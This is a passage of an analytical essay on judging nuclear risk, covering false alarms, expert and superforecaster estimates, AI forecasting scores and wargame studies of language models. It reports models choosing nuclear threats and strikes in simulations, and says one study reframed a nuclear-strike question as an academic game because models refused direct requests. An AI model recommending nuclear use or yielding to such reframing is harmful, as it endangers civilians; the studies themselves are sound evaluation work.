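Few of the 147 events in the last row could have convinced anyone that a war had begun, so they are weak evidence that people judge well when an alarm is convincing.

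Survivorship is also a problem, because if a mistaken launch had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. The chance of getting through five alarms is about 95% if *f* is 1% and about 17% if *f* is 30%, so a clean record would normally favour the lower value by nearly six to one. But if every failure killed everyone who could have counted it, anyone doing the counting would see a clean record whichever value was right. On one view, the record would then be no evidence for either value over the other.

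This is an extreme case, because a mistaken launch might not lead to a full nuclear war, and even a full war would probably leave some historians alive. Philosophers also disagree about whether to correct for survivorship in this way, since some think that being alive is itself evidence of having been in less danger. The safest conclusion is that the clean record may deserve even less than the small weight the calculation gives it.

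*f* measures the whole system of sensors, software, officers, procedures and leaders, not just human judgement, and there is no comparable figure for a machine.

### The reasons the officers gave

Defenders of human judgement can reply that their case rests on how the officers reasoned, not on the number of correct calls, which could be due to luck. The officers in 1980 gave three good reasons for disbelieving their screens: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers displayed made no sense, and the command posts were seeing substantially different things. None of these would have been true in a real attack.

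This is a fair reply, and it makes a 45% failure rate very hard to believe for an alarm like those of June 1980. People who understand why an alarm is false are likely to reject the next one of the same kind. The evidence is better for the Americans than for Petrov, because investigators wrote down the Americans' reasons within days or months. Petrov's became public years later, when everyone knew he had been right. But even the Americans' reasons come from officials who wanted to reassure a President or from senators who relied on interviews with the Air Force.

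A program could also apply the three reasons from 1980 as simple checks. But officers could also tell that the Pentagon was still there after 220 missiles had supposedly landed, a test that a programmer in the 1970s probably wouldn't have thought to include.

But the reconstruction of the 1980 alarms suggests that this flexibility has limits. The officers apparently needed a checklist option for not trusting the display and not knowing why it was misbehaving. They didn't have one, and they don't seem to have felt free to invent it. The display showed plain numbers that anyone could see were absurd. In the reconstruction's hypothetical case, the screen instead shows an assessment from a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not help then if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its answer.

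All these reasons are also reasons to reject an alarm. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" in the command posts after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. An enemy might deliberately send false data to get officers used to dismissing what they saw.

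## Expert judgement and forecasts of nuclear risk

The officers who rejected false alarms learned within hours that they were right, but people who estimate the chance of nuclear war rarely learn whether they were, even though governments act on their estimates. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. This fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew from the city that November before its troops were surrounded, so nobody can say whether 50% was a good estimate.

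### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well trained professionals and formulas predicted what a person would do, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would succeed at college. The professionals weighed the evidence themselves, while a clerk put a few facts into the formula. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

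William Grove and four colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. A professional may reach different conclusions after seeing the same file twice, and may give weight to a detail unrelated to the outcome. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that even adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights often beat experts.

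Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. A formula might give a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will expect him to stay at home. A duty officer who knows that someone is running a test on the warning computer has the same kind of knowledge.

Unlike missile tracking, nuclear war offers almost no past cases from which to build such a formula, but one can still be written. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has not happened in *n* trials, the chance of it happening in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). There were 80 years without nuclear use in war from 1946 to 2025, which gives 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the next year. Another standard starting assumption gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. The outcomes so far can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and both leave out 1945, the only year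 in which nuclear weapons were used in war. So the research on formulas is a good reason to trust software with missile tracks, but it doesn't show that a formula would predict nuclear war better than experts.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, also an American psychologist, tested experts' political forecasts. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a country's defence spending could rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave each answer a probability, for a total of more than 80,000.

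In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the average expert did little or no better than someone who gave each question's three possible answers the same chance. Simple rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue, did better than the experts. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields, although both groups beat undergraduates. The worst forecasters were experts who explained everything with one big idea, especially when they made long-range forecasts about their own subject.

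Nuclear proliferation seems to be a partial exception. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. A weapons programme takes years and needs large plants, which gives specialists evidence to use in their forecasts.

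In 1997, 11 experts gave a median chance of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave a nearly identical 30%. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and describes Tetlock's later work. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock helped to run the Good Judgment Project, which entered volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Those with unusually accurate records became known as superforecasters, and they outperformed both experts and intelligence analysts. However, most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about events one to six months ahead.

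### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of people such as firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert sees are reliably linked to particular outcomes. The expert must also have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. If either condition fails, the expert may still feel confident, but that confidence is no guide to whether the intuition is right.

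Klein had investigated a case relevant to warning work, from the Gulf War of 1991. The air defence officer on a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact that looked just like an American aircraft returning from a raid. He felt almost at once that it was a missile, and within about 90 seconds he ordered his crew to shoot it down. It was an Iraqi anti-ship missile, but he couldn't explain how he had known. Klein concluded that the missile had first appeared farther from the coast than the aircraft usually did, because it was flying lower. The officer had spent weeks watching aircraft return along that route, so he had been able to learn what was normal.

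Nuclear judgements differ greatly in how well they meet the two conditions:

| Task | Do reliable signs exist? | Is there prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a missile | Yes, because flight follows physical laws | Yes, within about half an hour |
| Telling a false alarm from a nuclear attack | Some, but each fault may look different | Only for false alarms |
| Predicting a missile test | Some, such as activity at a launch site | Yes, within days or weeks |
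| Judging whether a leader will use nuclear weapons | None that anyone has been able to check | Almost none |

American warning crews have tracked real missiles in war, including those Iran fired at Al Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, so they have experience beyond test flights. But a nuclear attack might begin with jamming or strikes on the sensors, which the crews have faced only in exercises.

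Experience is a poor guide to when a leader will carry out a nuclear threat. An analyst who has followed Moscow for 30 years has seen many nuclear threats and no nuclear use. Expecting leaders not to carry out such threats has been right so far, but neither the analyst nor a program has any exceptions to learn from, so neither can learn which signs would come before one.

### How likely experts think a nuclear catastrophe is

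Between March and May 2024, Williams and colleagues asked nuclear experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. To qualify, experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. A sample of the American public answered a shorter survey.

| Group | People | Median forecast | Range of the middle half |
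|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median comes to about 0.24% a year if spread evenly over 21 years, and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving 1% or less and another quarter giving 18.5% or more.

The fivefold gap between the medians is hard to explain. The survey asked everyone about four disputed issues, including how robust deterrence is and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. So the superforecasters don't seem to have been more optimistic about deterrence. They may have given more weight to the long period without nuclear use. The experts may have been more worried to begin with, since people who think nuclear war is likely have more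 reason to make a career of preventing it. The answers about where a catastrophe would start offer weak evidence of this. Experts who had chosen to answer questions on Korea gave it a 28% chance of being the source, against 20% from the others, although the differences for three other regions were not significant.

The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within months. The experts know more about weapons and doctrine, but it isn't clear that this knowledge helps. Long surveys also led to mistakes in both groups. Some people raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe both if an event happened and if it didn't, which is impossible. About a third of the participants had at least one answer thrown out, usually for this sort of inconsistency. A short program could have caught most of these mistakes,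 but it couldn't have been used to find the right numbers.

An earlier tournament produced similar results. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about catastrophic risks, including whether nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10%. The median estimate of the chance by 2100 was 8% among 12 experts and 4% among 88 superforecasters. For 2030 the medians were 1% and 0.5%.

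In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on the tournament's short-term questions that had come due, and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. People with good short-term scores had no consistent view of the long-term risks, so the scores couldn't be used to decide whose long-term estimates to believe. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason not to assume that superforecasters are reliable about unprecedented developments.

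In 2005, the Lugar Survey asked 79 specialists in non-proliferation and security how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Their median estimate was 20%. No attack happened, an outcome that had an 80% chance if that estimate was right.

### The estimates of 2022

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London during the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

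Later that year, Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reported the combined view of a team of professional forecasters recruited by the website. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% and the chance of a Russian nuclear test at about 7%. Neither happened. None of these figures contradicts the intelligence agencies' 50%, which applied only if Russian troops were surrounded, but a leader who heard 50% one day and 0.35% the next might not notice that the questions were different.

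The forecasters also disagreed about how a nuclear war would start. The Metaculus team thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause. In the survey by Williams and colleagues two years later, the superforecasters gave median probabilities of 0.5% for a deliberate detonation by 2030 and 0.1% for an inadvertent one, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The experts gave 1% and 1.3%. The benefit of better warning depends on which view is right, and the historical record isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

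The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, then held workshops in 2024 to find out why such estimates differ so much. The workshops covered possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. Each workshop used four invented crises, all beginning with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one step to the next. The later steps were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's first use of a nuclear weapon, American nuclear use and an attack on an American state.

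For one crisis with China, the highest estimate of the chance of an attack on an American state was about 20 orders of magnitude above the lowest. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold difference on each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. Extremely small estimates may also mean only that the person thought the event practically impossible.

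Expertise made no difference to the estimates. In discussion, most participants stressed how uncertain escalation is, but they gave much more confident estimates. On average, each participant put the chance that an all-out war would follow the path they thought most likely at 70% to 75%. But for every crisis, the participants favoured at least five different paths between them, so most of them must have been wrong about which was most likely.

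### How well AI now forecasts

ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, comes from the institute that ran the 2022 tournament. Some of its questions are from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others are about whether a data series, such as a share price or a count of violent incidents, will be higher on a later date. Forecasters receive a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. A lower score is better.

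In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 and members of the public about 0.121, where lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that the best language models scored about 0.122, even when they could see the crowd's forecast on the market questions. In October 2025 the institute projected from the trend in the models' scores that the models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

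Newer systems are better, but their published scores don't show that they have caught up with human forecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web in up to ten steps. After each search, it writes down a new probability and the evidence for and against it. It combines several independent runs into one forecast. Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, against three systems that led the benchmark's table in April 2026.

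Murphy also tested a simple method that used the market price for questions that had one and the historical frequency of similar events for the rest. Only his own system beat this method overall by a statistically significant margin, scoring 73.3 to its 69.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On the market questions alone, his system's lead was not significant, even though it had the market price to start from. That price largely reflects human judgement, so the result does not measure machine judgement alone. Murphy compared the systems with market prices and each other, not with superforecasters, so his results don't show whether the institute's projection was right.

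Without a web search or market prices, language models do much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that came due after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216. The newer Claude versions did no better than the older ones. On geopolitics the older Opus model scored 0.102 and the newer one 0.229, but with only 34 questions, chance may explain much of the gap. AI companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results suggest that a model's forecasts depend heavily on the information it can find, and in a nuclear crisis the most important facts would probably be secret.

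AI has done well in open forecasting competitions against people. Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup that both can enter. In summer 2025, a system from Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth. An AI system has since won a Cup for the first time, against a field that included many experienced forecasters.

But a Cup has only a few dozen questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that it takes about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier-score advantage of 0.02 over market prices, and roughly four times as many to detect an advantage of 0.01. The gap between superforecasters and the best models in 2024 was only about 0.026. In a field of hundreds, the winner of a short tournament also needs some luck. The Cup result shows that AI can now compete with very good human forecasters on short-range questions about public events, but not that it is better than they are.

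Scores from different sets of questions are even harder to compare. Murphy found that the difficulty of the questions explained 62% of the variation in performance. A good score may mean only that a forecaster had easy questions.

### AI forecasts in the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked five language models for forecasts about the American and Israeli war with Iran in early 2026, some of them about nuclear matters. They chose 11 moments in the war's first days and gave the models news reports from before each one. The models' training data ended before the war began, so it didn't include what happened.

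After strikes damaged Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, the researchers' questions included whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in the conflict and whether Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. Neither had happened by mid-March, when the researchers scored the answers. The probabilities below follow from those scores.

| Model | Nuclear weapons used | Iran leaves commitments |
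|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 | 15% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15% | 95% |

The models' average Brier score is about 0.01 on nuclear use, which looks excellent, but about 0.68 on Iran's commitments, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. They seem to have assumed that a government under attack would quickly abandon its treaties. The question about Iran was also vague, since "withdraw" could mean formally leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or just ending some inspections. Claude's written answer called a formal withdrawal unlikely.

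The comparison is also weak because no people answered the same questions, and the questions about nuclear use and Iran's commitments had no stated deadline. At least one model may also have seen later news. When asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, Claude mentioned a new supreme leader who was appointed several days later in the researchers' own timeline. The good scores on nuclear use are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because any low estimate would have scored well.

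### Why general accuracy settles little about rare events

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, as the median expert did, and another gives 1%, as the median superforecaster did. If there is no catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.01² = 0.0001, a difference of 0.0024. If each had also answered 99 ordinary questions, this one would change the gap between their average scores by only 0.000024, which is too small to notice.

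If no nuclear catastrophe happens by 2045, that will also be weak evidence about which of the two forecasts was right. This outcome has a 99% chance of happening if the true risk is 1% and a 95% chance if the true risk is 5%. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or 1.04, so someone who thought the two forecasts equally plausible in 2024 should believe in 2045 that the lower one has a 51% chance of being correct. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take 73 such periods without a catastrophe, or about 1,500 years.

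A catastrophe would provide stronger evidence about which forecaster was better. The higher forecast would score 0.9025 and the lower one 0.9801, and the higher one would have given the event five times the probability. Even that would be far from proof.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, even when the catastrophe happens. In that case, a third forecaster who had given it a chance of one in a million would score 0.999998, hardly worse than the 0.9801 of the person who said 1%, although one probability was 10,000 times the other. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would separate these two forecasters much more clearly after a catastrophe, but it too would barely separate them if none happened.

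Each run of Murphy's AI forecasting system submits no probability below 2%, which protects it from a terrible score when something unlikely happens. This minimum is sensible on ordinary questions, because if the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecast of 2% raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.0004. But if that event were a nuclear war, a government that used the 2% forecast to decide how much to spend on prevention would be overestimating the risk twentyfold.

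People or programs that forecast well on hundreds of questions have probably learned to look at base rates and to change their minds when the evidence changes, and both habits should help with nuclear questions. But a record made up mostly of forecasts between 10% and 90% doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 0.01%. Testing that would require hundreds of forecasts of around 1% on unrelated subjects. Even then, one would have to assume that skill with, say, rare financial events carries over to nuclear war.

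### Forecasts of more frequent events

One way round the problem is to ask about more frequent events that might lead to nuclear use. Williams and colleagues asked how likely each such event was to happen by 2030, and how much it would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if it did. Fighting counted only if it killed more than 500 people in a calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Change in risk, according to experts |
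|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | × 2.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | × 1.4 |
| Fighting between Russia and a NATO member other than the US | 10% | 5.5% | × 3 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | × 3.1 |

The first two columns of forecasts can be scored in 2030. If none of the five events happens, the experts' median forecasts will have an average Brier score of about 0.036 and the superforecasters' about 0.027. The superforecasters would score better on every question except Iran. Five questions are too few to establish which group forecasts better, but a few hundred similar ones would be a real test, and language models could answer them too.

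Such forecasts would also help people to revise their estimates of the larger risk. Take someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2045, a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan and a risk 2.3 times as high if the invasion happens. An invasion would raise this person's estimate to 11.5%. For the figures to be consistent, the estimate must fall to about 2.8% if 2030 arrives without an invasion:

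(5% − 0.25 × 11.5%) / 0.75 ≈ 2.8%

Without numbers like these, an expert can stay just as worried or as calm whatever happens.

However, the last column of the table will still have no score, because its judgements about what would happen after the event are as hard to check as the original forecast. For example, if two participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops who disagreed by a factor of ten on each of five steps learned the correct chance of the first step, they would still differ by a factor of 10,000 on the other four combined.

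Experts disagree about whether some events would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. In Williams and colleagues' survey, about half of the experts said that an accidental nuclear explosion would make a catastrophe more likely, but roughly 15% of participants said it would make one less likely, because it might frighten governments into being more careful. Many other events, such as a North Korean nuclear test, would not have changed the median participant's estimate.

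So that forecasts could be scored sooner, the survey also asked participants to predict what the median expert would say. Some research suggests that people forecast about as accurately under this method as when they expect to be scored against the truth. But the method rewards participants for knowing what their colleagues think, so if all the experts share a mistake, a participant who shares it too will get the best score.

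Smaller and more frequent events would be more useful for comparing people with machines. Every month a government could ask its analysts, a language model and a simple formula the same 100 questions about missile tests, airspace violations, military exercises and changes in nuclear alert. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's estimate, it could detect a Brier-score advantage of 0.02 after about four months and one of 0.01 after a little over a year. The questions would have to cover different events, since the answers to 100 questions about one crisis might all depend on the same decision. Nuclear alerts seem especially worth including, because countries have raised them several times without going to war. The Carnegie Endowment participants' figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's alert would come before a crisis had killed another 100 people, so there might still be time to act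 on a good forecast.

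## Language models and human experts in crisis simulations

Researchers can score a forecast once its deadline has passed, but advice in a crisis is harder to check because nobody finds out what would have happened if the leader had acted differently. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulations, observing what people or language models choose when they play leaders in an invented crisis.

### The same game for experts and models

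Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the most direct comparison. They recruited 214 national security experts with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The President's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

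The game had two moves. In the first, the teams set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second, they were told that the President had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. They then planned a response to China's reaction. Across both moves, the teams could choose from 21 actions, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes. No action was nuclear, and the designers made sure that no single action was the best.

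Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, received the same briefing and played 80 games each. In each game, the model wrote an imaginary discussion among six players and then gave the team's choices.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions chosen about as often as by people (of 21) | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
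| Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The first row shows how many actions each model chose about as often as people did, which does not measure how well it would advise them. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, 16, although it was the oldest and weakest of the three models. It was also the most likely of the three to fire on the Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically.

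The models were more aggressive than people in some ways. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose automated targeting with the AI weapon more often. After the misfire, all three models more often chose to increase defence production, and GPT-3.5 more often chose to call up reserves or start a draft. But all three chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. Lamparth and colleagues also subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. On this measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the human teams, as long as the models had first written out a discussion. *AI Arms and Influence* later oversimplified these results by describing the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

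Unlike the human players, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. The researchers called the result "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the choices. A government could therefore have learned very little from these models about how a hawkish cabinet would react. The researchers expected later models to write better discussions, and all three models are now several generations old.

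### Students and newer models

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students, not experts, in four exercises from American university courses. The exercises covered the Middle East, US-China tensions over trade and Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played a government, company or other organisation. In each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options.

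In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, the range was 16% to 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from choosing at random among three to six options.

Part of this fall may come from the mix of exercises. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so the second-round average excludes it. The number of decisions suggests that only one group of students played each part. If so, the results don't show how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups of students would have agreed only a third of the time, the best models matched the students as often as another group of students would have.

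The students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students were in the middle of the range. Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement with people doesn't measure the quality of a choice.

### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

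Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne adapted the list from an "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw a description of each option but not its number on the ladder.

In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. If it chose a nuclear option, even just a warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace the choice with an option up to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but didn't know it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

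The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each level.

| | Nuclear warning or above | Limited nuclear use or above | Threat to destroy cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because an accident escalated its chosen action, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

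The Common Dreams headline that AI opted to use nuclear weapons "95% of the time" is wrong because the figure is a share of games, not decisions. The models made about 650 decisions. Payne counted 28 at or above the level of limited nuclear use, excluding each game's last turn, which had no following turn to show the opponent's response. The last turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more, so such choices made up between 4% and 11% of all decisions. Even these include threats to destroy cities, which rank above limited use on the escalation ladder but involve no explosion.

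The models rarely backed down. Nuclear moves, including warnings, led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to where they were before the crisis. They chose it 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions. Most people would call that a withdrawal, though Payne writes that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. More accurately, no model ever gave up anything it had held at the start.

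### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

An obvious criticism is that the models escalated because the game rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side that got far enough ahead won outright, and in games with a deadline the side with more territory at the end won. Nuclear strikes also wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

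Another rule made the first use of a nuclear weapon more valuable, because a threat to destroy cities earned much less territory until someone had used one. Some of the briefings also encouraged nuclear use. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

GPT-5.2 did worse under these rules when it showed restraint. In games without a deadline it mostly held back, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline it escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond every time and won six out of eight. Payne sees this as evidence that training gives the model a reluctance to escalate that yields under pressure. The results could equally mean that the model worked out late how to win.

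Payne's paper doesn't directly answer the criticism of the rules, but it does answer a related one, that the Cold War setting led the models to act out what they had read about the Cold War. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. That difference in behavior also partly answers the criticism of the rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, so the rules rewarded escalation without forcing it.

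Payne could also say that real crises reward a willingness to take risks, as Schelling argued, and that a game without such a reward would be unrealistic. This is fair, but a real leader who gained territory by destroying cities would have to face the consequences, most of which the game left out. It would help to run the same games with a score that counted the dead. It would also help to have people play under the existing rules, because if they also used nuclear weapons in 20 out of 21 games, the finding would reflect the game's design rather than anything specific to machines.

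### One question at a time

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives a much calmer picture of the models. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of the eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

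In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also chose no escalation most often, at 58%, so it was not simply more or less aggressive than the others.

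The models' answers varied widely by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. This may be prejudice picked up in training, or it may reflect real policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

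Models gave the same answer all five times on an average of 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On about a quarter of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Nuclear use in under 2% of answers seems to contradict nuclear use in 95% of games. Much of the gap comes from counting different things. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, from both players together. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

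1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

With a 10% chance per choice, it would be 96%. The choices in a game aren't independent, because one nuclear strike tends to lead to another, but the calculation shows how a rare choice becomes likely to happen at least once when there are many chances to make it. Payne's totals also include accidents and threats to destroy cities, but the benchmark would count such a threat only as a threat.

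The rest of the gap probably comes from the task. In the benchmark, a model answers one question about each crisis, with no opponent, no score and no earlier defeat to make up for. Real crises involve many decisions and an opponent, as Payne's games do, but a leader's staff might also ask a model a single question, as the benchmark does. Neither result shows how AI in general behaves in a nuclear crisis.

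### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) changed only the language. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch would win at once with no risk of retaliation. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Some models had refused to answer when asked outright about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

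Each model answered 30 times in each language and situation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch.

| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---:|---:|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Far ahead | 40% | 0% |

The other two Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, and so did Gemini Pro 3.1 when Alpha was far ahead. The remaining five models launched in most runs regardless of language.

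The language a model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese. With the same prompt and no instruction about reasoning, it launched in only 40% of runs, so the instruction itself had a surprisingly large effect.

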